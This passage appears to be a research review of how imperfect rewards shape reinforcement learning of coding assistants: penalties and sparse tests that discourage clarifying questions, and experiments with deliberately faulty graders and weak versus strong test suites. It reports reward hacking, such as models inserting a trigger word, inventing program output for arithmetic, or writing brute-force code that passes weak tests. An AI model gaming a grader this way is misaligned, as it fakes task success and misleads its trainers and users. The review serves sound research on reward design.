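Dividing by 0.025 multiplies the penalty by 40. With plain pass/fail rewards and groups of eight, the division multiplies an advantage by at most about three, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

If a refund test catches one of the four guesses, that guess's reward drops to 0. The advantages become +0.31 for each conversation with a question, +0.47 for each guess that passed and −2.64 for the one that failed. Guessing now has an average advantage of −0.31, so a single failure reverses the direction of the update. But the gap between asking and guessing is only 0.62, compared with 2 in the group where every conversation passed.

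This matters when training contains both kinds of group. Asking earns more raw reward overall than not asking if more than one group in five contains such a failure, but after normalisation the share must exceed three in four. The break-even coverage of 0.15 is therefore too optimistic for GRPO on tasks where the rest of the program nearly always works.

The effect is weaker on harder tasks. At s = 0.6, all eight programs would get the rest of the task right only 1.7% of the time, and failures for other reasons keep the standard deviation large. At s = 0.95, all eight would do so 66% of the time. The pressure against asking would therefore grow as the assistant gets better at the parts the tests check.

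Subtracting a penalty for asking has the same effect when every program fails. The assistants that asked score −0.05 and the others score 0, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with penalties on long answers. Subtracting a penalty hurt task performance at every strength they tried. They instead multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer, so a failed attempt scores 0 whatever its length.

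Making the penalty multiplicative doesn't help when nearly every attempt succeeds. Li, Lou and colleagues prove that a correct answer of above-average length then gets a negative advantage, however small the penalty. They discard groups in which every attempt earns the maximum reward. Collaborative training could do the same, so that those groups would no longer discourage asking, though this wouldn't encourage it either.

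Another option is to skip the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. The advantages in the all-pass group would then be −0.025 and +0.025. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics and found that changes to the normalisation made little difference, with final accuracy ranging from 0.497 to 0.537 across four variants. That task had no questions to penalise, so the result suggests that the division is harmless by itself but doesn't show whether it remains so when combined with a small penalty for asking.

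*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a closer case, in which a model recommends items and its reward is the fraction of people who named them. An item named by one person in 40 could get the same advantage as one named by all 40. Training became unstable for one model, but another trained well with a control on answer length, so this amplification of small rewards need not ruin training.

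### Credit for the share of tests passed

With an all-or-nothing reward, the value of one question depends on whether the rest of the program works. Suppose a function has four hidden requirements, the tests check all of them perfectly, and the visible part works 90% of the time. If the assistant guesses three of the requirements at g = 0.4, the chance s that everything else passes is only 0.9 × 0.4³ = 0.058. Asking about the fourth then adds 0.032 to the pass rate, less than the penalty for the question. Asking about all four raises the pass rate from 0.02 to 0.73, far more than the total penalty of 0.20. An assistant that rarely asks might never learn this, because its first few questions seem useless.

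Rewarding the fraction of tests passed avoids this problem, since each requirement earns credit separately. But it also means that ignoring a rarely tested requirement barely lowers the reward. A violation that shows in 5% of tests lowers the reward by 0.05 on average, however many tests there are, so asking gains at most 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275. With all-or-nothing reward and s = 0.6, the gain is 0.13 with ten independent tests and rises to 0.33 with 100.

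Partial credit can even reinforce a violation that a test has caught. Take eight programs and ten tests, one of which checks refunds:

| Programs | Tests passed | A, all-or-nothing | A, fraction passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that handle refunds correctly | 10 | +1.29 | +0.70 |
| 3 that count refunds | 9 | −0.77 | +0.45 |
| 2 that always crash | 0 | −0.77 | −1.72 |

The programs that count refunds are better than the group's average, so fractional credit makes them more likely.

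In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared fractional credit with all-or-nothing reward on fully specified programming problems. They trained three models for 768 steps, one of them with two algorithms, which gave four comparisons. In their main set-up, fractional credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. The final success rate with one attempt per problem was 40.9% for fractional credit and 40.6% for all-or-nothing reward. For another model, the rates were 44.2% and 46.4%, respectively. With 16 attempts per problem, fractional credit did worse in all four comparisons.

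To see why, the researchers examined 392 tasks on which no sampled program had passed every test. A language model compared each program with a correct one and judged whether it needed a small repair or took the wrong approach. In 57.4% of the tasks, the update made at least one program with the wrong approach more likely and at least one that was close to correct less likely. One task asked for the product of all the other numbers in a grid, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplied everything into one enormous number and divided. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it scored higher than a program with a better method and a small error.

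These comparisons count any program that passes the tests as correct, so they don't measure false positives. Results from ColBench hint at what partial credit would do in collaborative tasks. Before training, Zhou and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B assistant solved 22.4% of the tasks and passed 34.2% of the tests, so its failed programs passed only about 15% of theirs. Most of the failures the tests caught were therefore broad. Narrow violations, like counting refunds, were either rare or missed by the tests, and partial credit doesn't help in either case.

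### Where the argument could fail

Asking may still help the assistant with the parts that the tests check. For example, a simulated user who explains refunds might also mention empty lists. If asking raises s from 0.60 to 0.66, it gains 0.06 even at c = 0, slightly more than the penalty for asking. Results on ColBench suggest that asking helps substantially, either in this way or because the tests do cover withheld details. When Zhou and colleagues let the models converse with the user instead of answering at once, success rose from 6.9% to 22.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.2% to 40.4% for GPT-4o. An assistant trained on ColBench is therefore unlikely to stop asking questions altogether, but it could learn to ask only about the kinds of detail that the tests check.

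Asking can also lower s. A refund filter adds code that can fail, for example by crashing on an order without a status. If that happens in one program out of 20, s falls from 0.60 to 0.57. Asking about an untested requirement then reduces the reward by 0.03, even if questions carry no penalty.

Coverage may also be highest for the requirements that matter most, since test writers presumably think of those first, and an average c would then overstate the harm to users. But asking is most valuable when a requirement is unusual, because guesses are then likely to fail, and test writers may overlook unusual requirements too. Suppose half of the requirements are conventional, with g = 0.8 and c = 0.9, and half are unusual, with g = 0.1 and c = 0.1. Average coverage is 0.5, yet the reward reflects only 22% of the true gain from asking. Which tendency is stronger is an empirical question. Qi and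 colleagues found that inadequate tests mostly trace back to something the requirement left unstated, which suggests that the tendency to overlook unusual requirements is stronger.

Finally, k may be zero, as in ColBench, whose reward includes neither a penalty for questions nor a discount for long conversations. If s stays the same, asking then earns more than guessing at any c above zero, and low coverage only weakens the signal. At c = 0 the two earn the same. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive in *Rate or Fate?* that when a grader accepts good and bad answers equally often, training has no systematic direction and the model's habits drift. Training would therefore not systematically push an assistant that seldom asked at the start to ask more. So sparse tests can fail to teach asking even when it carries no penalty, but they can teach an assistant *not* to ask only if asking lowers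 the reward in some way.

Penalties for asking are common, though they don't always apply to questions directly. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) describes discounting, which shrinks the reward with every step, as a way to stop a model from asking indefinitely. *Ask When It Pays* (2026), which studies robots that look for objects, multiplies the score for each success by a factor that falls with every question. If a question multiplied the reward by 0.95 in the example above, asking would no longer raise the expected reward when c is below about 0.09. In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty for long conversations but add a judge's score for engagement, so a question may raise the total reward.

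Tool calls, like clarifying questions, fetch missing information, and experiments show that small penalties change how models use them. In *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), a model that chose tools for genomics questions made 1.0 to 1.6 calls per question with a redundancy penalty and 2.0 to 2.3 without one. Its peak accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty, at 51.2% against 49.2%. In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a moderate penalty on tool calls also improved performance, but a large one reduced accuracy.

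A moderate penalty works there because only useful calls improve the graded answer. A question about an untested requirement doesn't change the grade, however much it helps the user, so the same penalty would remove it along with the useless questions.

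## Models and experiments with deliberately faulty rewards

The comparison between asking and guessing describes a single moment, but training repeats it over hundreds or thousands of updates, so the effect of a grading error could fade, persist or grow. Researchers test this by training models against graders whose errors they control. Some conclude that errors only slow learning, while others have seen a faulty grader ruin a model that was learning well. Whether the model can learn to cause the errors explains most of the disagreement.

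### A model with random errors

Rad and colleagues describe a grader by two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that it accepts a correct answer, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. The difference between them is *Youden's index*:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that accepts every correct answer and half of the incorrect ones has J = 0.5. A grader that accepts both kinds at the same rate has J = 0, and one that accepts incorrect answers at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative J.

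Let p be the probability that the model gets a particular task wrong. Under GRPO, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · J · p²(1 − p)² / σ(p)

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Since the pass rate is q = TPR − J·p, σ(p) equals √(q(1 − q)).

The fraction J/σ(p) is the average gap in advantage between a correct and an incorrect answer, because correct answers earn J more reward on average and GRPO divides by the standard deviation. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because an update requires both correct and incorrect answers to compare. The other appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's internal scores change.

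Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p tends to move. When J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. When J is zero, p has no systematic direction. When J is negative, p rises towards 1 and training makes the model worse.

The size of J affects only the speed, which Rad and colleagues describe as "rate, not fate". If the grader never rejects a correct answer, p eventually shrinks as 4/(η²Jt²), so the time to reach a given low error rate is proportional to 1/√J. Cutting J to a quarter of its value doubles that time.

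The result has two limits that matter for coding assistants. First, if p is exactly 1, it stays there whatever J is, because training has no correct answer to reinforce. An assistant that never asks about refunds and never guesses the right convention can't learn even from a perfect refund test. Second, many training set-ups add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The value of p then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. That point depends on J, so a weaker grader leaves more errors however long training runs.

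### Random errors on Python problems

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each problem's tests, treated the verdict as the truth, and flipped it at random at a chosen rate. They trained with GRPO for 1,410 steps, using groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

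| J | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as the model predicts. The claim about the end point has less support, because the settings with positive J were still up to six points apart when the runs stopped. Rad and colleagues say they are "agnostic" about where the curves would end.

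Two graders had J = 0.3. The model learned less from the one that accepts all correct programs and 70% of incorrect ones, which is more like a sparse test suite. Rad and colleagues relate this to how fast errors shrink late in training, but their late-stage formula predicts the opposite order. The full equation gives the right order at the start of training. With p at 0.87, σ is about 0.44 for the grader that accepts too much and 0.19 for the one that rejects too much, so learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with the latter. When most programs are wrong, a grader that accepts 70% of the wrong ones can reward many more incorrect programs than correct ones.

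Random errors also did little damage in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, where Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one point of the 89.0% from clean training, and with 30% it fell by about two points. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing a group flips the sign of all its advantages, so the average update still points in the right direction if fewer than half of the groups are reversed.

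The arrangement of the errors mattered even at a fixed error rate. Reversing the results of 10% of individual programs left the model at 86.3%, compared with 88.3% when reversing 10% of groups, although the lower figure comes from only two runs. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a task came up again. They warn that their experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots", a category that includes a missing refund test.

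Real graders don't make independent errors either. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between grading errors in the same group. By a standard formula for correlated samples, eight such verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may come from problem difficulty, which affects all eight answers. The dependence is clearer with a fixed test suite, which always gives copies of the same wrong program the same verdict.

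### Planted systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced systematic errors in the reward instead. Each error depended on a property of the answer, such as whether it contained a particular word, so the model could make the error more or less frequent by changing how it wrote.

The models had to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Since the exact result is known, a perfect grader could run alongside the faulty one and record the model's true accuracy throughout. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four attempts at each sum, and then tested them on 500 new sums.

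| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
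| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

They sort the outcomes into three kinds. In a *delay*, true accuracy lags behind clean training but ends up at a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises but levels off too low, and in a *collapse*, it falls.

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. OLMo was still well behind at 80.0% after 500 steps, which suggests that some delays are long. A model can also learn to avoid a systematic false negative. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then learned arithmetic.

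Accuracy plateaued when nearly correct answers also earned the reward. The models quickly learned to get close, and by about step 50 the false positive rate was nearly 1. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, so the advantages within a group were zero and learning stalled. Accuracy didn't fall, because getting close to the right sum doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right.

Both words guaranteed the reward, but they had very different effects. Models trained with "Certainly" put it at the start of an ordinary worked solution. Those trained with "python" began to write Python code for the sum and make up its output, instead of doing the arithmetic. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one model wrote a plausible short program and reported −33.054.

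These patterns held over three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same delays, plateaus and collapse.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

To explain the difference between the words, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They compute every answer's advantage with the perfect grader, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger. Suppose a group has two correct answers and two wrong ones, with advantages of +1 and −1. If a trigger appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. A negative value means that answers with the trigger tend to be worse than the rest.

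They then chose about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its answers and trained a separate model with each as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Phrase that guarantees the reward | Conditional advantage | Answers containing it at the start | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
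| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that accompanied good answers led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare. For phrases that accompanied bad answers, the result depended on how common the phrase was at the start. "Let me verify" was rare enough for correct answers to outcompete it, and the model ended up almost as good as after clean training. "Reason step by" was about twice as common, and the model trained with it learned to repeat the instructions over and over without answering.

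The grader's initial error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepts nearly correct answers so that it accepted errors in only one direction. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward kept pushing them to overestimate or underestimate. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the grader error that ruined the other models had no effect on it.

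Grader errors that were hard to trigger did less harm. When the grader accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the models mostly failed to hit the range reliably, and training was usually just delayed. Unreliable triggers also did less harm. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer ended in complete collapse, and at 50% the models didn't exploit the word. At that rate, a wrong answer containing the word earned 0.5 on average, less than a model that can do the sums earns by answering correctly.

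### Fixed and moving error rates

The two sets of findings are partly compatible. Rad and colleagues' equation allows J to change over time, but their experiments hold it fixed. In Egashira and colleagues' plateaus, the model itself drives the false positive rate to 1. Because the grader also accepts every correct answer, J falls to 0, the value at which learning stops in Rad and colleagues' equation.

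The equation for p doesn't explain collapse as easily. The "python" grader never rejects a correct answer, so its J can't go below zero and the equation never predicts a decline. The equation treats all wrong answers as one class with a single acceptance rate, but the "python" grader always accepts one kind of wrong answer and never accepts the others, and training shifts the model towards the accepted kind.

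Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of grader errors in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that the kind of error a grader makes affects the outcome more than how often it errs. Random errors usually slow training, though they can also lower final accuracy if training time is limited or a KL penalty applies. False positives that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. One of the studies, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a language model as the grader, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

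The survey therefore favours Egashira and colleagues' account as the more general one, and treats "rate, not fate" as a special case that applies when errors are random. Even for random errors, "rate, not fate" has exceptions. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the grader flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still positive, at 0.4.

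The agreement is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of studies. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so their survey sorts the literature by the same idea it supports. Of the 46 studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also note that no theory yet covers errors that depend on the answer and that a model can exploit.

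They put weak unit tests in a third group, systematic errors that the model can't exploit, which erode accuracy gradually or do limited harm. They base this on Zhang's experiment with MBPP's original tests. Throughout 400 training steps, about 15% of the programs those tests accepted failed a much larger set of tests, and Zhang's audit found that about half of those were actually wrong. The classification is debatable for an untested requirement, since leaving out a refund filter takes no skill. Each weak test suite in that experiment let through different mistakes, whereas guessing instead of asking is a single habit that could be rewarded in thousands of tasks.

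### When the same mistake passes in many tasks

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolate that difference in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct product and exactly one wrong answer. The overall error rate was therefore constant, and only the number of problems that shared the same wrong answer varied.

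Before training, about 13% of the answers the grader would accept were wrong. GRPO training lowered that share by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer and raised it by 66 points when all 64 problems shared one. The difference arises because all the problems train the same weights. When the grader accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the network becomes more likely to give that answer on every problem, and a rejection has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave every problem a separate copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

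Their analysis suggests, as a rough rule, that training amplifies a shared wrong answer when the proportion of problems that accept it, weighted by how often the model gives it there, exceeds the model's current pass rate. The rule ignores other effects of about the same size, and the direction of the change could reverse with a different optimiser and step size. Li and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis about why studies of language models disagree. If the rule carries over to language models, a habit of assuming the usual convention would be more likely to spread than a mistake that passes in only one task.

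### Applying the results to an untested requirement

None of these experiments involves a user or a withheld requirement, so what follows is inference. Among programs that meet every requirement except possibly the refund one, the tests accept all those that handle refunds correctly and a share 1 − c of those that don't. The true positive rate is therefore 1 and the false positive rate is 1 − c, so J for the refund requirement equals its coverage, c.

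If the misses were random, they would delay learning. The table applies Rad and colleagues' equation to an assistant that gets refunds wrong 60% of the time and everything else right. It shows the initial learning speed as a share of the speed with full coverage. The equation assumes very large groups, so the last column uses advantages recalculated for groups of eight.

| c | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
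|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 1% |

Groups of eight do worse at low coverage because most contain no failure and so produce no update. If coverage instead varies by task, so that a share c of the suites always catch the error and the rest never do, the speed is c.

Within one task the tests are fixed, and the error is systematic. For the shop's function, the eleventh test catches programs that drop refunded totals but still divide by the number of all orders. It misses programs that ignore refunds altogether. If 40% of programs are correct at the start and each mistake accounts for 30%, coverage starts at 0.5, and a model with J fixed at 0.5 predicts that errors will eventually disappear.

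Training removes only the mistake that the test catches. If the other programs keep their proportions, 57% end up correct and 43% ignore refunds. All of them pass and coverage for the remaining mistake is 0, so learning stops at a plateau. As in the arithmetic experiments, the false positive rate climbs to 1 because only undetected errors are left.

Li and colleagues show that the proportions hold at the theoretical optimum of training with a KL penalty. They may not hold under ordinary gradient updates, which favour whichever passing program is already more common, because it appears in more attempts and so is reinforced more often. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the kind of correct answer that is most common at the start eventually displaces the others. The algorithm rewards a wrong program that always passes just as it rewards a correct one, so guessing could crowd out asking even when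 questions carry no penalty and both earn the same reward, as long as some attempts still fail for other reasons. The steady share in Zhang's experiment suggests that any such effect is slow, at least for small models on fully specified tasks.

The program's overall quality still seems most likely to plateau. An answer containing the word "python" earned the reward whatever else it said, but a program that ignores refunds must still pass every other test. The assistant will probably keep improving on the tested parts, while its handling of refunds, which is untested, stays the same or gets worse.

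The assistant could still lose the habit of asking questions. "Certainly" held accuracy down without destroying it, because a model could write the word and also do the sum. Guessing is closer to "python" in this respect, because an assistant can't both ask about refunds and guess. Guessing is also common from the start in assistants that rarely ask questions, and its conditional advantage is negative wherever guesses are usually wrong. A penalty on questions would add to the pressure against asking.

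Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty grader with the perfect one at regular intervals. When they used the perfect grader on every tenth step, most runs that had plateaued were only delayed. With "python", training still collapsed unless they used it on every second step. The average J over all steps was above zero in both cases, so it doesn't reliably predict whether training will collapse. Using the perfect grader on every tenth step probably failed because a model that has stopped giving correct answers has nothing for it to reward. If asking behaves the same way, a few tasks with good refund tests would help an assistant that still asks occasionally, but would do little for one that has stopped.

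## Training the same model on weak and strong tests

In the arithmetic experiments, researchers planted the errors. They can study the effect of a sparse test suite more directly by training two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, one with weak tests and one with strong tests, and comparing them on new problems. Several groups have done roughly this. Most wanted to show the value of a test generator they had built, so their comparisons often change more than the number of wrong programs that pass. In all of them, the model sees the whole task at the start and cannot ask a user questions.

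### A sudden drop in accuracy

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 8,520 programming contest problems whose tests include tricky cases and very large inputs. To see whether the stronger tests mattered, they mixed in problems with weaker tests, including some from the training set of DeepCoder, an earlier open coding model. Some incorrect programs passed all of DeepCoder's tests for a problem but failed the official ones. Midway through training on this mixture, accuracy on the held-out problems suddenly dropped.

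Chen, Yang and colleagues suspect the model had learned to skip corner cases or write slow brute-force programs, and that the benchmark's stricter tests then rejected its code. Only one curve supports the result, and this explanation for it is a conjecture. Adding problems also changed the mix of tasks, so the two runs differed in more than their tests.

Training runs can also fail midway for reasons unrelated to tests. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model repeatedly on the same 160 software-repair tasks, using two public training set-ups. With both, the model reached a success rate of about 70% before training became unstable. The fixes included giving no reward for badly formatted output and removing numerical differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. Chen, Yang and colleagues used a different set-up,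 but a single drop is still weak evidence about its cause.

In a second run, Chen, Yang and colleagues added problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed its own tests. Such problems produce false negatives. The model stopped improving at a lower level, and the researchers guess that it had stopped using correct algorithms after they failed. If so, false negatives can do lasting harm in real training, although they mostly caused delays in the arithmetic experiments.

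### Tests that never time out

*HardTestGen*, a poster by He, Choi and colleagues (2026), provides some independent support for the idea that weak tests produce slow code. It describes a contest problem about a row of squares with different heights. A player starts on any square and moves right as long as the next square is no higher than the current one. The task is to find the longest possible run of moves. The simple solution tries every starting square and counts the moves from each.

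This program finishes instantly on a row of 20 squares. It is also fast on long rows of random heights, because each run soon reaches a higher square. But on a row of 100,000 steadily descending squares, it makes about 5 billion moves and runs out of time. A better program goes along the row once. The slow program would give the right answer on every input if it had enough time, so the two programs get different results only on tests with a long descending row.

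*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared models trained on two versions of CodeContests, a collection of contest problems. The original version has more tests per problem, but few of its inputs are large enough to expose a slow algorithm. On hard problems, the rate of failures from exceeding time or memory limits was 28.9% after training on the original version and 15.8% after training on the newer one, CodeContests+. The tests differ in other ways too, but none of those differences would obviously lead a model to write slower code.

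This is a real case of the patterned gap discussed earlier. The tests for many problems lacked the same kind of input, and the model trained on those tests was worse at what those inputs would have checked.

### Stronger tests that also accept more correct code

Contest websites usually keep their tests secret, so *CodeContests* added extra tests made by randomly altering known inputs. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two agents to replace these extra tests. The generator agent reads the problem, considers what mistakes a contestant might make, and writes a program that produces inputs, along with about 20 commands that make the program vary their size and type. The validator agent writes a program that checks whether each input obeys the rules in the problem statement. When an input breaks a rule, the validator program reports the violation and the generator agent revises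 its work. A correct solution then supplies the expected outputs.

Some problems have many right answers. For example, a problem may ask for an ordering of tasks in which each task comes after the ones it depends on. Comparing a program's output with one stored answer would reject the other valid orderings, so another agent writes a checker, a program that decides whether an answer is valid.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested both versions on 10,166 problems with 1.72 million programs submitted by contestants, each labelled correct or incorrect. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. About a third of the old generated inputs broke the rules of their own problem, and problems with several right answers had no checker. The smallest version of the new collection has 25 tests per problem on average, compared with 101 in the old one, but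 it has over 80% more problems whose tests reliably accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) finds that many of the new tests are too alike.

The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with each version and evaluated it on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. With the new tests, the model's success rate was 96.5% instead of 95.8% on easy problems, 81.2% instead of 78.6% on medium ones, and 34.0% instead of 32.9% on hard ones.

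These gains can't all be attributed to better coverage. A suite that rejects nearly every program, right or wrong, makes most groups of attempts fail together, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The old tests may have done worse largely because they left the model with fewer usable problems. It is also unclear whether the two runs used the same problems. One passage of the paper describes the problem sets as identical, while another implies that the new run used a filtered subset with especially reliable tests.

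The same difficulty affects *HardTests*, a collection of 26,600 contest problems by He, Choi and colleagues (2025). They generate its tests with *HARDTESTGEN*, in which a language model writes some small inputs directly. The model also writes programs that generate random inputs, inputs for each kind of answer (such as "yes" and "no"), and inputs designed to make particular bad solutions fail, like the long descending row. Up to eight human-written solutions supply the expected outputs, and He and colleagues keep a test only when solutions agree on its output.

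The tests were run on programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model, and their results were checked against the official verdicts. TACO is an older collection whose test inputs were written directly by a language model. The figures are averages over four difficulty levels.

| Tests | Accepted programs that were wrong | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 39% | 21% |
| HardTests, small inputs only | 58% | 8% |
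| HardTests, without the inputs aimed at bad solutions | 35% | 8% |
| HardTests, all inputs | 21% | 8% |

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 5,000 problems with either TACO's tests or the full HardTests suites. On 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, its success rate with one attempt was 38.5% before training. This fell to 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and rose to 39.4% after training with HardTests. The chance of solving a problem within ten attempts was 56.2% before training, 57.1% with TACO and 64.8% with HardTests.

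The difference with one attempt is equivalent to fewer than three problems, and another of their experiments suggests it may mean little. They fine-tuned the same model on its own programs and measured its success rate with one attempt. The rate was 36.0% after training on programs that had passed, 34.0% on programs that had failed, and 32.8% on a random mixture. A mixture should score between the other two, so gaps of a point or two are probably noise. The difference with ten attempts, equivalent to about eight problems, is more convincing.

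But TACO's tests also rejected far more correct programs, so the training comparison can't separate the two kinds of error. A cleaner experiment would train one model on each of the suites in the table's last three rows. Those suites reject almost the same share of correct programs, but the share of accepted programs that are wrong ranges from 21% to 58%, so comparing the resulting models would come close to isolating the effect of false positives. He and colleagues trained only on the full suites and TACO's.

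*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) compares training on tests from two sources, sampling 16 tests per problem from each to keep the number equal. It concludes that its generated tests are highly effective for training. However, it also changed the software that runs the programs and selected the 3,000 training problems separately for each source.

### Rewards that reach the maximum too soon

In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared tests on four related models with 7 billion parameters. Themis is a test generator much like the one behind CodeContests+, with an extra step that reduces each suite to about 20 tests. Ye and colleagues have models of different sizes write faulty solutions, then keep the tests that those solutions fail. With the best test-writing model, the reduced suites caught 94.7% of the faulty programs in an evaluation, compared with 89.3% for TACO's tests. This comparison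 may favour Themis because the researchers made the faulty programs for the evaluation the same way they made the ones used to choose the tests.

This table gives the models' success rates on LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Before training | Trained with TACO's tests | Trained with Themis's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9% | 17.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.6% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
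| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 15.9% | 18.7% | 20.1% |

By the paper's measure, the new tests halved the share of wrong programs that passed. Training with TACO's original tests raised the models' scores by 2.8 to 8.0 points, and using the new tests instead added only another 0.6 to 1.4. TACO's tests were evidently good enough to produce most of the improvement. All four models improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the models are closely related.

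The problems, solutions and tests in KodCode all come from language models. When Ye and colleagues trained the last of the four models on 10,000 random KodCode problems, the average reward quickly approached 1, which left the model little to learn from. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 15.9% to 16.4%.

This resembles the plateaus in the arithmetic experiments, but easy problems would have the same effect as weak tests. Removing problems that were easy or had few tests raised the score to 17.5%, and adding Themis's tests to the filtered collection raised it to 19.4%. The second gain is better evidence about the tests because the filtering had already removed the easy problems. It suggests that weak tests can waste much of a training run without making the model worse.

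### When almost nothing else changes

Two studies come closer to changing only the tests, but their results differ on how much the tests matter. Zhang's experiment, discussed earlier, used the small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and 250 MBPP tasks. Zhang trained one version of the model with rewards from MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other with rewards from the extra tests in EvalPlus, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang trained each version five times. Before seeing the results, Zhang registered the analysis and chose 1.5 percentage points as the smallest loss that would count as harm.

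The versions trained on weak tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training than those trained on strong tests. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with the stricter tests, they finished 0.20 points behind. The uncertainty range runs from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind, so even the largest loss in that range is well short of the 1.5-point threshold. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and again found no loss as large as 1.5 points.

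This is the best evidence that weak tests can do little harm, but there was little gain to lose, because even with the strict tests, training improved the first model's held-out scores by only about two points. A loss of 0.74 points would be about a third of that gain. The strict tests were also flawed and rejected some programs that were arguably correct.

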